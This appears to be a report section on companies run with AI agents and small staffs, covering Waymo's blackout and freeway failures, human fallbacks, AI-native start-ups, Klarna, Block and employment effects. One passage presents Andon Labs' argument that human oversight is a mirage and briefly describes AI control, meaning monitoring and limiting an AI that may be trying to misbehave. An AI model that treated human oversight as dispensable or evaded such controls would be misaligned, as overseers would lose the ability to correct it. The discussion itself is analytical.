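### The San Francisco blackout

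On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

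Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars that had been in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them because of ordinary traffic or other drivers. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

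The remaining stops caused disproportionate disruption. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. The surge had overwhelmed two fallbacks at once, the staff who advised the cars and those who answered calls from the emergency services.

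Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The staffing numbers support his view. Each car's request for help was reasonable, but hundreds of cars hit the same problem on the same evening, and Waymo had only enough staff for an ordinary Saturday.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask staff less often. This reduces the staff's workload by leaving more decisions to the cars. It is probably the right choice for dark traffic lights, which the cars usually handled well. In a blackout where the cars handled the lights badly, the same change would replace visible delays with errors that nobody reviews.

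### The freeway restrictions

California next intervened over cars that had kept moving. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 in November, and that another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections. On 11 November the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from driverless operation on freeways until it shows that it has fixed the problem. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts this as the second such halt of the year.

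KQED's account doesn't mention any of the cars requesting help. If none did, more remote staff would not have kept them out of the closure. Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, which also suggests a correlated failure. The department responded by restricting what the cars may do, which works whether or not a car detects a problem.

Waymo told Markey that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than people driving in the same areas. But an automated system can be safer than people on average and still need a fallback for days when many of its units fail together.

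### Whether human oversight is a mirage

Technology leaders often promise that there will always be "humans in the loop", but they don't specify who those humans are or what the loop is, as Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) points out. Lawmakers rely on the idea too. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. In the United States, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wants policymakers to ensure remote assistance meets clear safety benchmarks before robotaxi companies expand further.

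Andon Labs disagrees. "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage," it states on its company page on the website of its investor, Y Combinator. It wants to build organisations that run without humans in the loop and make them safe through AI control, which studies how to prevent harm even from an AI that is trying to misbehave, for example by limiting its access and monitoring it with other software. Andon Labs argues that running real businesses this way will expose problems before they can cause widespread harm.

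Companies that already use agents seem to want both automatic controls and human oversight. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, surveyed 370 executives who help govern AI in their firms. Of these, 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. Human oversight of high-impact decisions was rated highly critical by 40%, but this figure isn't directly comparable because it excludes those who rated it critical. In ten interviews, practitioners said it is hard for a firm to have a person oversee every agent and every decision. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so benefits if firms conclude that people can't do this alone.

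Andon Labs' criticism holds for one common form of oversight, in which a person approves a stream of requests or waits for an agent to admit doubt. The blackout, the school bus and the 49 unseen errors are all examples of how that can fail. But the company's own record is evidence that people still help. In Project Vend, an employee who had not been assigned to oversee anything spotted that the onion contract was illegal after two agents had missed it. Automated checks work well when the rule is clear, as when Vaid's AI reviewer caught almost every cheat, but neither agent in Project Vend had identified a rule to check.

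### Making the fallback work better

Making actions reversible reduces the loss from a mistake, whoever makes it. If a company holds every payment to a new supplier for a day, it can cancel a wrong one with a phone call. But someone has to notice the mistake within the day, and a sent email or leaked customer data can't be taken back. Stopping is not always safe either, as in the case of the ambulance behind a stationary Waymo car.

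Random audits are a way to find errors that agents don't escalate. Suppose the company with 10,000 daily decisions checks 200 of the unescalated ones at random, which takes another 2.5 people. At an error rate of 0.5%, the auditors will find one error a day on average and miss the other 48, and on more than a third of days they will find none. Audits are therefore a poor way to catch individual mistakes, but they are much better at revealing a fault that affects many decisions. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the same sample will contain about ten errors, and the company will notice the problem that day.

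Audits also provide the error rate that the escalation rule needs. Once a firm knows that its agents get 4% of damaged-parcel claims wrong, it can base the threshold on that figure rather than on how confident the agents sound. It can also test its reviewers by adding known errors to their queue, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

Widening an agent's authority in stages limits the damage from its mistakes while the firm checks how reliable it is. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes that small firms start with agents that can only read and draft, then let them prepare actions for approval, and only later let them complete standard cases alone and escalate every deviation. It would keep hiring, pay and large payments out of the early stages. The paper includes no trial, but the approach makes sense if the firm demands enough evidence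 at each stage. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.1%, the firm needs to check about 3,000 decisions and find no errors. A new model from the supplier may behave differently, so the count should start again after each change, though few firms will want to wait that long when an update promises to save money.

A company can also limit its work to what its people can support. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will put fewer cars on the road if necessary. An online shop could pause new orders when its queue of exceptions grows too long. It would lose sales, but it wouldn't have to choose between letting a 44-day backlog build up and having staff spend only 43 seconds on each case.

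Keeping some routine work for people is the most direct way to counter the loss of skill, but perhaps the hardest to justify on cost. If people handled 1% of the company's 10,000 decisions from start to finish, without seeing what an agent would have done, the work would take ten hours a day. That would add 1.25 people to a fallback staff of 2.5, for cases that agents could have settled at almost no cost. Simulated practice is cheaper. Waymo trains its remote staff on recordings of real events and requires them to recertify every six months. But simulations can't include faults that nobody has foreseen, as Bainbridge warned.

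## Operating companies with agents and small staffs

People still do most of the work at ordinary companies, so few of these companies need people as a fallback for AI agents. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, find that US firms commonly use AI to help people with their tasks (66%) and rarely report job cuts (2%). Some companies do have very small staffs, but most accounts of them come from their founders, their investors or the firms that sell them software.

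### Start-ups built around AI

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) provides the best measurements so far. It covers start-ups that went through Y Combinator, a Californian programme that funds and trains new companies, between 2020 and 2024. According to *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm* (Buteau), 990 of the 2,891 companies had publicly tagged themselves as AI start-ups, and the other 1,901 were the comparison group. The January 2025 staff numbers came from Revelio Labs, which compiles public career profiles. About 77% of the companies could be matched to its data.

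According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, AI start-ups had about 13 workers on average, compared with 42 at other start-ups. Much of that gap reflects differences in industry and age. The AI companies were 25% smaller than start-ups from the same industry and intake.

| | AI-native start-ups compared with similar start-ups |
|---|---|
| Staff, Y Combinator companies | 25% fewer |
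| Staff, wider sample of US start-ups | 12% fewer |
| Share of engineers | 13% higher |
| Share of managers | About 15% lower |
| Share of entry-level workers | About 15% lower |
| Hierarchy | Half a seniority level flatter |
| Company valuation | Comparable |

The AI tag describes what a company sells, and a company that sells AI software can still run its own office in the ordinary way. Kim and Koning tried to separate selling AI from using it internally. AI start-ups named tools such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot in their job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other start-ups, but naming these tools didn't predict a smaller staff. Building AI into the product predicted a staff about ten people smaller.

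Gamma, which sells AI software for making presentations, serves millions of users with about 30 employees. Its customers make their own slides with the software, so Gamma doesn't need more designers as it gains customers, as a design agency would. Meyer's *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped* also compares Legion Health, an AI psychiatry company with 28 staff, with Intellect, which relies on human therapists and has 446. The comparison would be more informative if it included the number of patients each company treats.

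The study is good evidence that companies selling AI can stay small, but much weaker evidence that agents can run a company. It also can't establish cause, because founders who prefer small teams may be drawn to AI products, and investors' enthusiasm for AI may have raised the valuations. However, the staffing data are almost two years old, and agents can do far more now.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating AI's effect in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*. They followed 94,789 US start-ups founded before ChatGPT's release and used the jobs staff held just before then to estimate the share of each start-up's tasks that generative AI could affect. A start-up with every task exposed cut employment by 8%. The average start-up had 11 employees and 31% of its tasks exposed, which implies a fall of about 2.5%, or roughly a quarter of one job. More exposed start-ups also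 became more likely to reach the top quarter for sales per employee, and jobs at additional new start-ups roughly made up for those lost.

Some companies may not know where AI would help them. In the experiment *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers told some of 515 high-growth start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest.

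### Companies with one employee

International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) reports figures from Stripe, which processes payments for many small online businesses. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of one-person businesses taking in over $1 million more than doubled, and the numbers taking in over $5 million and over $10 million nearly tripled. Stripe does not attribute all of this growth to AI.

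These growth rates don't show how many companies there were at the start, and a tripling from 20 would matter much less than a tripling from 2,000. They also measure sales, and a business can have high sales but little profit. A person reselling $1 million of shoes may earn less than someone selling $200,000 of software.

Claire Vo's company ChatPRD, which makes an AI tool for product managers, has more than 100,000 users. Vo says she is its only full-time human employee and has nine AI agents, including Sam, which handles sales enquiries, and Polly, which manages her calendar. She is a good example of how much one person can now manage, though she may also use part-time staff or freelancers. Because Vo still works there, ChatPRD is closer to a well-equipped one-person business than to a company that runs without its owner.

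### Klarna's return to human service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim about AI replacing service staff. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. These made up two-thirds of its customer service chats, and Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also said that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11, and that it expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

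The 700 was an estimate of workload, not a count of people dismissed. Most of Klarna's service staff worked for outside contractors, so losing them would hardly have changed its own headcount. That headcount also fell, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because people left and Klarna had stopped hiring.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely on flexible hours, so that anyone who wanted to reach a person could. It kept its AI assistant, although many commentators treated the change as an admission that the AI had failed. That November Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

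Unlike the other human fallbacks, described in the previous section, the revised arrangement lets customers ask for a person even when the assistant is confident, so a person reviews some of the mistakes the assistant misses. It won't help customers who don't realise their answer was wrong.

Klarna's 2026 finances don't show whether the assistant was worth it. Third-quarter revenue rose 12%, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026), which credits the better results to more payments and slower growth in transaction costs. wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) puts revenue at $1.01 billion and reports that profit fell short of expectations. Klarna still made a net loss, though a smaller one. Customer service is one of many costs at a lender, and a small rise in unpaid loans could easily wipe out $60 million.

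### Block's bet on a smaller staff

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, went much further than Klarna. In February 2026 it said it was cutting its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. HCAMag reports that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to "intelligence tools" and said that a significantly smaller team using them "can do more and do it better".

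Dorsey said this when he announced the cuts, so it was a prediction. Testing it would require comparing at least a year of figures on outages, fraud losses, complaints and new products with the same figures from before the cuts. Revenue alone wouldn't be enough, because customers can stay with a payment company long after its service gets worse.

The cuts may also have been a correction for overhiring. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and hired heavily during the pandemic, so even after the cuts it was about 50% larger than it had been then. Its share price rose sharply on the news. An executive who has hired too many people has good reason to attribute layoffs to AI, since investors would rather hear that the company is ahead of everyone else than that its management made a mistake. The two explanations could both be true, and Dorsey's statement doesn't help to separate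 them.

Shortwave, which makes AI tools for email, went from 15 employees to six after parting with people whose use of AI wasn't good enough, its founder told The Star for *Built to stay small* (2025). He said he was relying on agents instead of layers of management, but he also planned to hire a few people back.

### A law firm that regulators allowed

Garfield AI is unusual because a regulator examined its arrangements before it opened. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims courts. At launch it charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a letter threatening legal action, which is too little to cover a solicitor's time reading the file.

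The regulator's conditions resemble the approval gates described earlier. Garfield needs the client's approval before it takes a step. It can't propose case law, because language models tend to invent cases. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces. Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded Garfield, checked every document himself at first and planned to move to checking samples.

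If Young spends three minutes on each £2 letter, he brings in £40 an hour before any other expense. If he checks only one letter in 20, an hour of checking covers £800 of letters. The business therefore depends on how soon he can safely stop reading every letter, as he plans to. Debt collection is a good place to find out, because the letters are repetitive, the sums are limited, and the other side has every reason to point out mistakes. A law firm handling divorces couldn't copy the arrangement so easily.

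### More code and somewhat more software

Software companies have gone furthest in using agents, and they record almost everything their engineers do, so they are the best place to check whether more activity means more output.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can check before accepting. In records for 802 developers, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

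AI doesn't explain all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with practice. Most of the benefit was in code written since 2022. The estimated gain in older code was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero, so a bank with 30-year-old systems may benefit less.

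People don't seem to have responded to the public target by gaming it, for instance by splitting one change into three. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat.

But people checked less of the work. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The company had told engineers to produce more, but nobody seems to have planned to weaken the human fallback.

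Monthly spending on the company's main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Spending per change rose more than tenfold, to about $19. For a developer who costs $12,000 a month, the $856 adds only 7%, so the company could afford it even at the lower estimates of the gain, provided the extra changes were worth having.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that stores much of the world's software. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but released only 1.3 times as many new versions. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects. The number of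 new apps rose in four large app stores, but people didn't spend more time on new apps in total, judging by ratings and downloads.

The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is the weakest-step problem discussed earlier. People still have to review the code, decide what to release and find users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of such a stage, with both inputs given equal weight, is:

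Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code arriving, H is the human effort spent on it, and Y is the output. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, and an unlimited supply raises it only to 1.26. Beyond that, a company can increase output only by putting more people into the next stage or automating it too.

The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, for which a team can be sure of having users. They also can't show whether the new apps were bad or people hadn't found them yet.

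### GitHub's rewrite

Some jobs avoid most of these obstacles. In 2026 GitHub used agents to rewrite the program behind its Copilot coding assistant, moving it to Rust, a faster programming language. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a project that GitHub couldn't have afforded before agents. It came to more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks, and the AI usage cost roughly $120,000, according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

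GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Stephen Toub led the work, but teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect it to other software. The $120,000 does not include his pay or theirs.

Nobody read all of the new code. It arrived in 128 pull requests, at an average of 11,000 lines per working day, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, about a hundred times the size of a typical change at the company He and colleagues studied. The team relied heavily on automated tests, which suit a rewrite because the old program already defines the correct results. Bun, another programming tool, had a similar rewrite with a test suite of a million checks. Willison (2026) reports that "barely anyone noticed" the switch and estimates the AI bill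 for Bun's rewrite at $165,000.

In GitHub's own tests, the new program ran three to six times as fast as the old one in the standard setup. But Copilot already had users, so the agents didn't have to work out what those users wanted. A company that expects agents to build a new product at the same speed, 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks, will probably be disappointed.

### When the AI is people

A company with a small staff may also be relying on workers elsewhere. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete a purchase on any shopping website. According to the indictment, the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed them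 by hand.

Presto Automation sold American restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors. The company had claimed that the system removed the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders needed human help.

Neither business would have been dishonest if it had described itself accurately. Waymo also has remote staff in the Philippines, and said so when a senator asked. A company can reasonably start with people doing nearly everything and automate the work as it learns, and many investors would fund that. But they need to know the escalation rate. At 2%, contractors are a fallback for the software, while at close to 100%, the software mainly passes customers' requests to contractors. Someone using the app may not be able to tell the difference, because the parcel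 arrives in both cases.

### Why revenue per employee misleads

Start-ups now judge themselves by annual recurring revenue per full-time employee, according to MIT Sloan. *AI Startups Run 40% Leaner Teams* gives two figures often cited in this debate, $3.48 million per employee at AI-native start-ups and $580,000 at traditional software companies. Even if both are right, they don't show that employees at AI-native start-ups are six times as productive.

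The invented companies below each sell $10 million of services a year.

| | Ordinary company | Company using agents |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 | 10 |
| Wages | $7.5m | $2m |
| Contractors | None | $3m |
| Computing | $0.5m | $6m |
| Profit or loss | $2m profit | $1m loss |
| Revenue per employee | $200,000 | $1m |
| Value added per employee | $190,000 | $100,000 |

The company using agents looks five times as productive as the other when measured by revenue per employee. It looks less productive when measured by value added, which is revenue minus what a company buys from other firms, because most of its revenue goes to its contractors and its computing supplier. A count of employees would also have left out Nate's contractors and Klarna's outsourced service staff.

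Computing bills are the newer part of the problem. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, writes that start-ups are spending as much as before or more, as money moves from payroll to AI usage. The shift doesn't save money, but it may still be a good trade, since a company can cut its computing bill in a slow month more easily than it can dismiss people.

Investors pay for the loss in the last column. A start-up that charges $10 for work costing $11 can grow very quickly, and its revenue per employee will look best when it is losing the most money. If the model supplier is also selling below cost to win customers, the $11 understates the true cost of the work. Recurring revenue can mislead too, because start-ups often calculate it by multiplying their latest month's revenue by 12, which counts customers who will cancel before the year is out.

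Average sales per person also look higher when failed companies are left out. Suppose 1,000 founders each start a business with agents and no staff, and 990 of them give up within two years. The ten that remain may average $2 million in sales per person, and journalists will write about those ten. The same sales spread over all 1,000 founders come to $20,000 each.

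## What happens to jobs and pay

A business that never employs anyone can still eliminate jobs by taking customers from companies with staff. It can also create jobs elsewhere if its low prices leave those customers with more money to spend. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the model that most researchers use to weigh these effects against each other.

### Tasks, prices and new work

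In the model, making a product takes a series of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever can do it more cheaply. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, so each unit of the product needs less labour. It also lowers costs, and if prices fall, customers buy more and firms need more of the work that people still do. New tasks that people do better than machines may also appear.

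Suppose 100 people prepare accounts for small businesses. Each set of accounts takes ten tasks that cost £10 each in wages, so it sells for £100. Agents then take over four of the tasks at £1 each, and competition pushes the price down to the new cost of £64. The number of jobs is now:

jobs = 100 × 0.6 × 0.64^(−e)

The 0.6 is the share of tasks that people still do, and e measures how strongly sales respond to the price. The last column of the table adds a new task, a phone call to explain the accounts. The call costs £10 in wages and customers value it at exactly £10, so sales don't change.

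| Response to price (e) | Rise in sales | Jobs | Jobs with the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 75 | 88 |
| 1 | 56% | 94 | 109 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 117 | 137 |

Employment therefore falls if customers buy only slightly more when prices drop, and rises if they buy much more. If the firms face little competition and keep charging £100, sales don't rise, only 60 jobs remain, and the owners keep the £36 saved on each set.

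Higher demand is much less likely to save jobs in an agent-run company. If agents do 98% of the work, a set of accounts costs £11.80. Even with e at 1.5, sales grow to about 25 times their original level and only 49 of the 100 jobs remain. Keeping all 100 would take a fiftyfold rise in sales, and few small businesses need fifty sets of accounts. Their owners would spend the savings on something else, perhaps a new kitchen, which would create work for builders rather than accountants.

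AI has already created some new tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a survey of Danish workers from late 2024. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the chatbots, rising to 17% where employers actively promoted chatbot use. The tasks included checking AI output and fitting the tools into existing work. Koch and Wellbrock describe a whole job of this kind, that of an "integrator", who knows how a firm actually handles its invoices and complaints and can turn that knowledge into limits and instructions for an agent. But a firm needs only a few integrators, and agents may learn to do part of their job.

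### Jobs lost without a layoff

An agent-run company can reduce employment at competing firms without causing layoffs. Suppose ten accounting firms employ 1,000 people in total, and 15% leave each year for other jobs or retirement. The firms normally hire 150 replacements a year, or 600 over four years. Then a new company with five staff and many agents takes a fifth of the market over those four years. The old firms shrink by 50 people a year to 800 by hiring fewer replacements. They hire about 355 people over the period instead of 600. Employment falls by about a fifth and hiring by about two-fifths.

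The people the firms would have hired lose out, and most of them will never know it. A survey of whether AI has led companies to cut jobs would miss all of this, because the new company had no jobs to cut and older companies would truthfully blame their cuts on losing customers. The finding by Bonney and colleagues that only 2% of US firms report job cuts from AI is therefore weak evidence about this kind of displacement.

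Comparing firms before and after they adopt AI leaves a similar gap, because a company founded last year has no earlier period to compare. To find the effect, researchers would need tax and payroll records that cover every firm, including the smallest, and show its age, sales, hires, departures and number of contractors. They could then check whether new firms employ fewer people per million dollars of sales than new firms used to, and whether older competitors stop hiring in markets where the new firms win customers.

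Even detailed payroll data can miss new companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known US study, mainly follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and few of them have under ten employees. Such data can show that established firms are hiring less, but not whether their customers have moved to a new company with hardly any staff.

### Missing office workers and missing beginners

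The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) cites this estimate from a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses job data, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers retrain. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote, because employers never hired them.

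We would expect this pattern if agents displace people by reducing hiring, but the researchers note that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have caused it. The size of the gap also depends on the trend chosen for comparison. If the trend for white-collar employment growth after 2019 were a quarter of a percentage point lower each year, the gap would be about 0.9 million.

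Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tracked young workers' employment using records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the rest. That left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

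Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms haven't been dismissing young people faster, so the gap comes from hiring. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown where people mostly use it to help them work.

New graduates seem to be affected too. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), estimates that those with the most AI-exposed degrees were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries.

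### Studies that find little change

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to Danish government records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations heavily exposed to AI, including accounting, customer support and software development. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users had done no better or worse than similar workers who didn't use chatbots, and the researchers could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%.

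Early-career employment also fell in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If AI caused the fall, it didn't do so simply by letting the firms that used it hire fewer beginners.

Yale's Budget Lab measured how the mix of occupations across the US labour market had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The researchers reasoned that large-scale automation by AI would leave fewer people in the jobs at greatest risk, but they found broad stability. Their update of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

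Even recent graduates look fairly secure in the national household survey. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in their unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but this broader rate showed no significant rise either.

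### Why the results differ

Several of these findings can be true at once. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed jobs in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those workers is at most about 1% of total employment, which is easy to miss in a study of all workers. Unemployment can also stay flat while careers get worse. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed, but the Census Bureau's researchers would see that she earns less.

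The Danish study ends in December 2024 and covers chatbots, not agents, so it can't rule out larger effects now.

The payroll data may also exaggerate the decline. For 2022 to 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 13 percentage points between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations in the ADP data. In a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Large firms and exposed jobs make up a larger share of ADP's sample than of the whole economy.

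In the ADP data up to June 2026, the gap halves from 18 points to 9 after the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates' prospects, but it understates AI's effect if AI hurts graduates because it can do what they learned at university.

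Remote work is another possible cause, since beginners are harder to train at a distance. Economists at the New York Fed think it accounts for much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment, according to McKinsey Quarterly. Allowing for remote work barely narrows the gap in the ADP data, but another team using online career profiles found that it narrowed the gap considerably. The timing also makes it less clear that AI is the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study which found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began falling in 2022, when hardly anyone was using ChatGPT.

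The evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners for jobs exposed to AI is now fairly strong, because the decline appears in both American payrolls and Danish government records. AI is a likely cause, but nobody has established how much of the decline it explains. None of the studies of this decline measures agent-run companies separately, and there are still too few of these companies to affect national figures.

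### Pay and the labour share

The evidence on pay is even less consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in exposed occupations. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They found that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations dropped by 6.7% after 2023. The drop was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, and there was no significant effect on top earners.

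A firm's average pay can rise just because it stops replacing junior staff. If it has ten juniors on £30,000 and ten seniors on £60,000, the average eventually rises from £45,000 to £60,000 as the juniors leave, without anyone getting a raise. The effect on an individual's pay depends partly on which tasks AI takes over. An accountant who no longer has to type in receipts can spend her time on harder work and charge more for it. If AI gives the tax advice and she is left typing in receipts, many more people can do her job, and her pay will probably fall.

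The US labour share, the part of national income that workers receive in wages and benefits, reached a record low of 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a labour share below half since records began in 1929.

AI could lower labour's share of income by replacing workers or by raising profits. Companies that sell chips and computing have earned enormous sums from data centre construction, and the share falls when profits grow faster than wages, even if wages are rising. Economists were debating the share's decline long before chatbots, and blamed dominant companies, weaker unions and the movement of factories abroad.

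A rough calculation suggests that the missing office jobs aren't the main cause. If each of the 1.5 million jobs would have cost an employer $100,000 a year, the total is $150 billion, or about 0.5% of an economy of just over $30 trillion. AI's contribution would be smaller still if it caused only some of those jobs to go missing.

Agent-run companies could have a much larger effect if they became common. In the accounting example, wages at first make up the whole £100. When agents do 98% of the work, wages are £2 out of £11.80, or 17%. Most of the rest goes to the model supplier, which also employs people, but far fewer per pound it receives.

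### The jobs that remain

Handling exceptions could become either a very well-paid job or a badly paid one. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the pay of people who back up agents rises with how much they know that the agents don't. A tax specialist who can settle the one case in fifty that the agents can't will be expensive to hire. Someone who only confirms that a photograph shows a school bus competes with everyone with good eyesight and an internet connection, which is one reason a company can hire for that job wherever wages are lowest.

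Exception handlers may have more bargaining power than would be expected of such a small group. If three reviewers settle all 200 cases that a company's agents escalate each day, a walkout would leave 200 more customers waiting each day. The company can weaken that power by splitting the work among several contractors or by letting agents decide more cases alone.

Agents can't stack shelves, so physical work is safe until cheap robots arrive. But when an agent plans every step, workers have less knowledge that employers will pay for. A delivery driver who once knew the best route now follows the same instructions as someone who started yesterday. Andon Labs guarantees the pay of Andon Market's staff, but an ordinary employer could let the agent set wages, and an agent that interviews hundreds of applicants by phone can soon learn the lowest wage each will accept.

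Pay for physical work also depends on how many people want it. If office workers who can't find office jobs start applying to shops and warehouses, wages there will face downward pressure even though machines can't do the work. Better-paid jobs may be growing elsewhere. In *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect growth in healthcare, construction and management. They put about 60% of growing employment in the best-paid two-fifths of jobs and more than 70% of declining employment in the worst-paid two-fifths.

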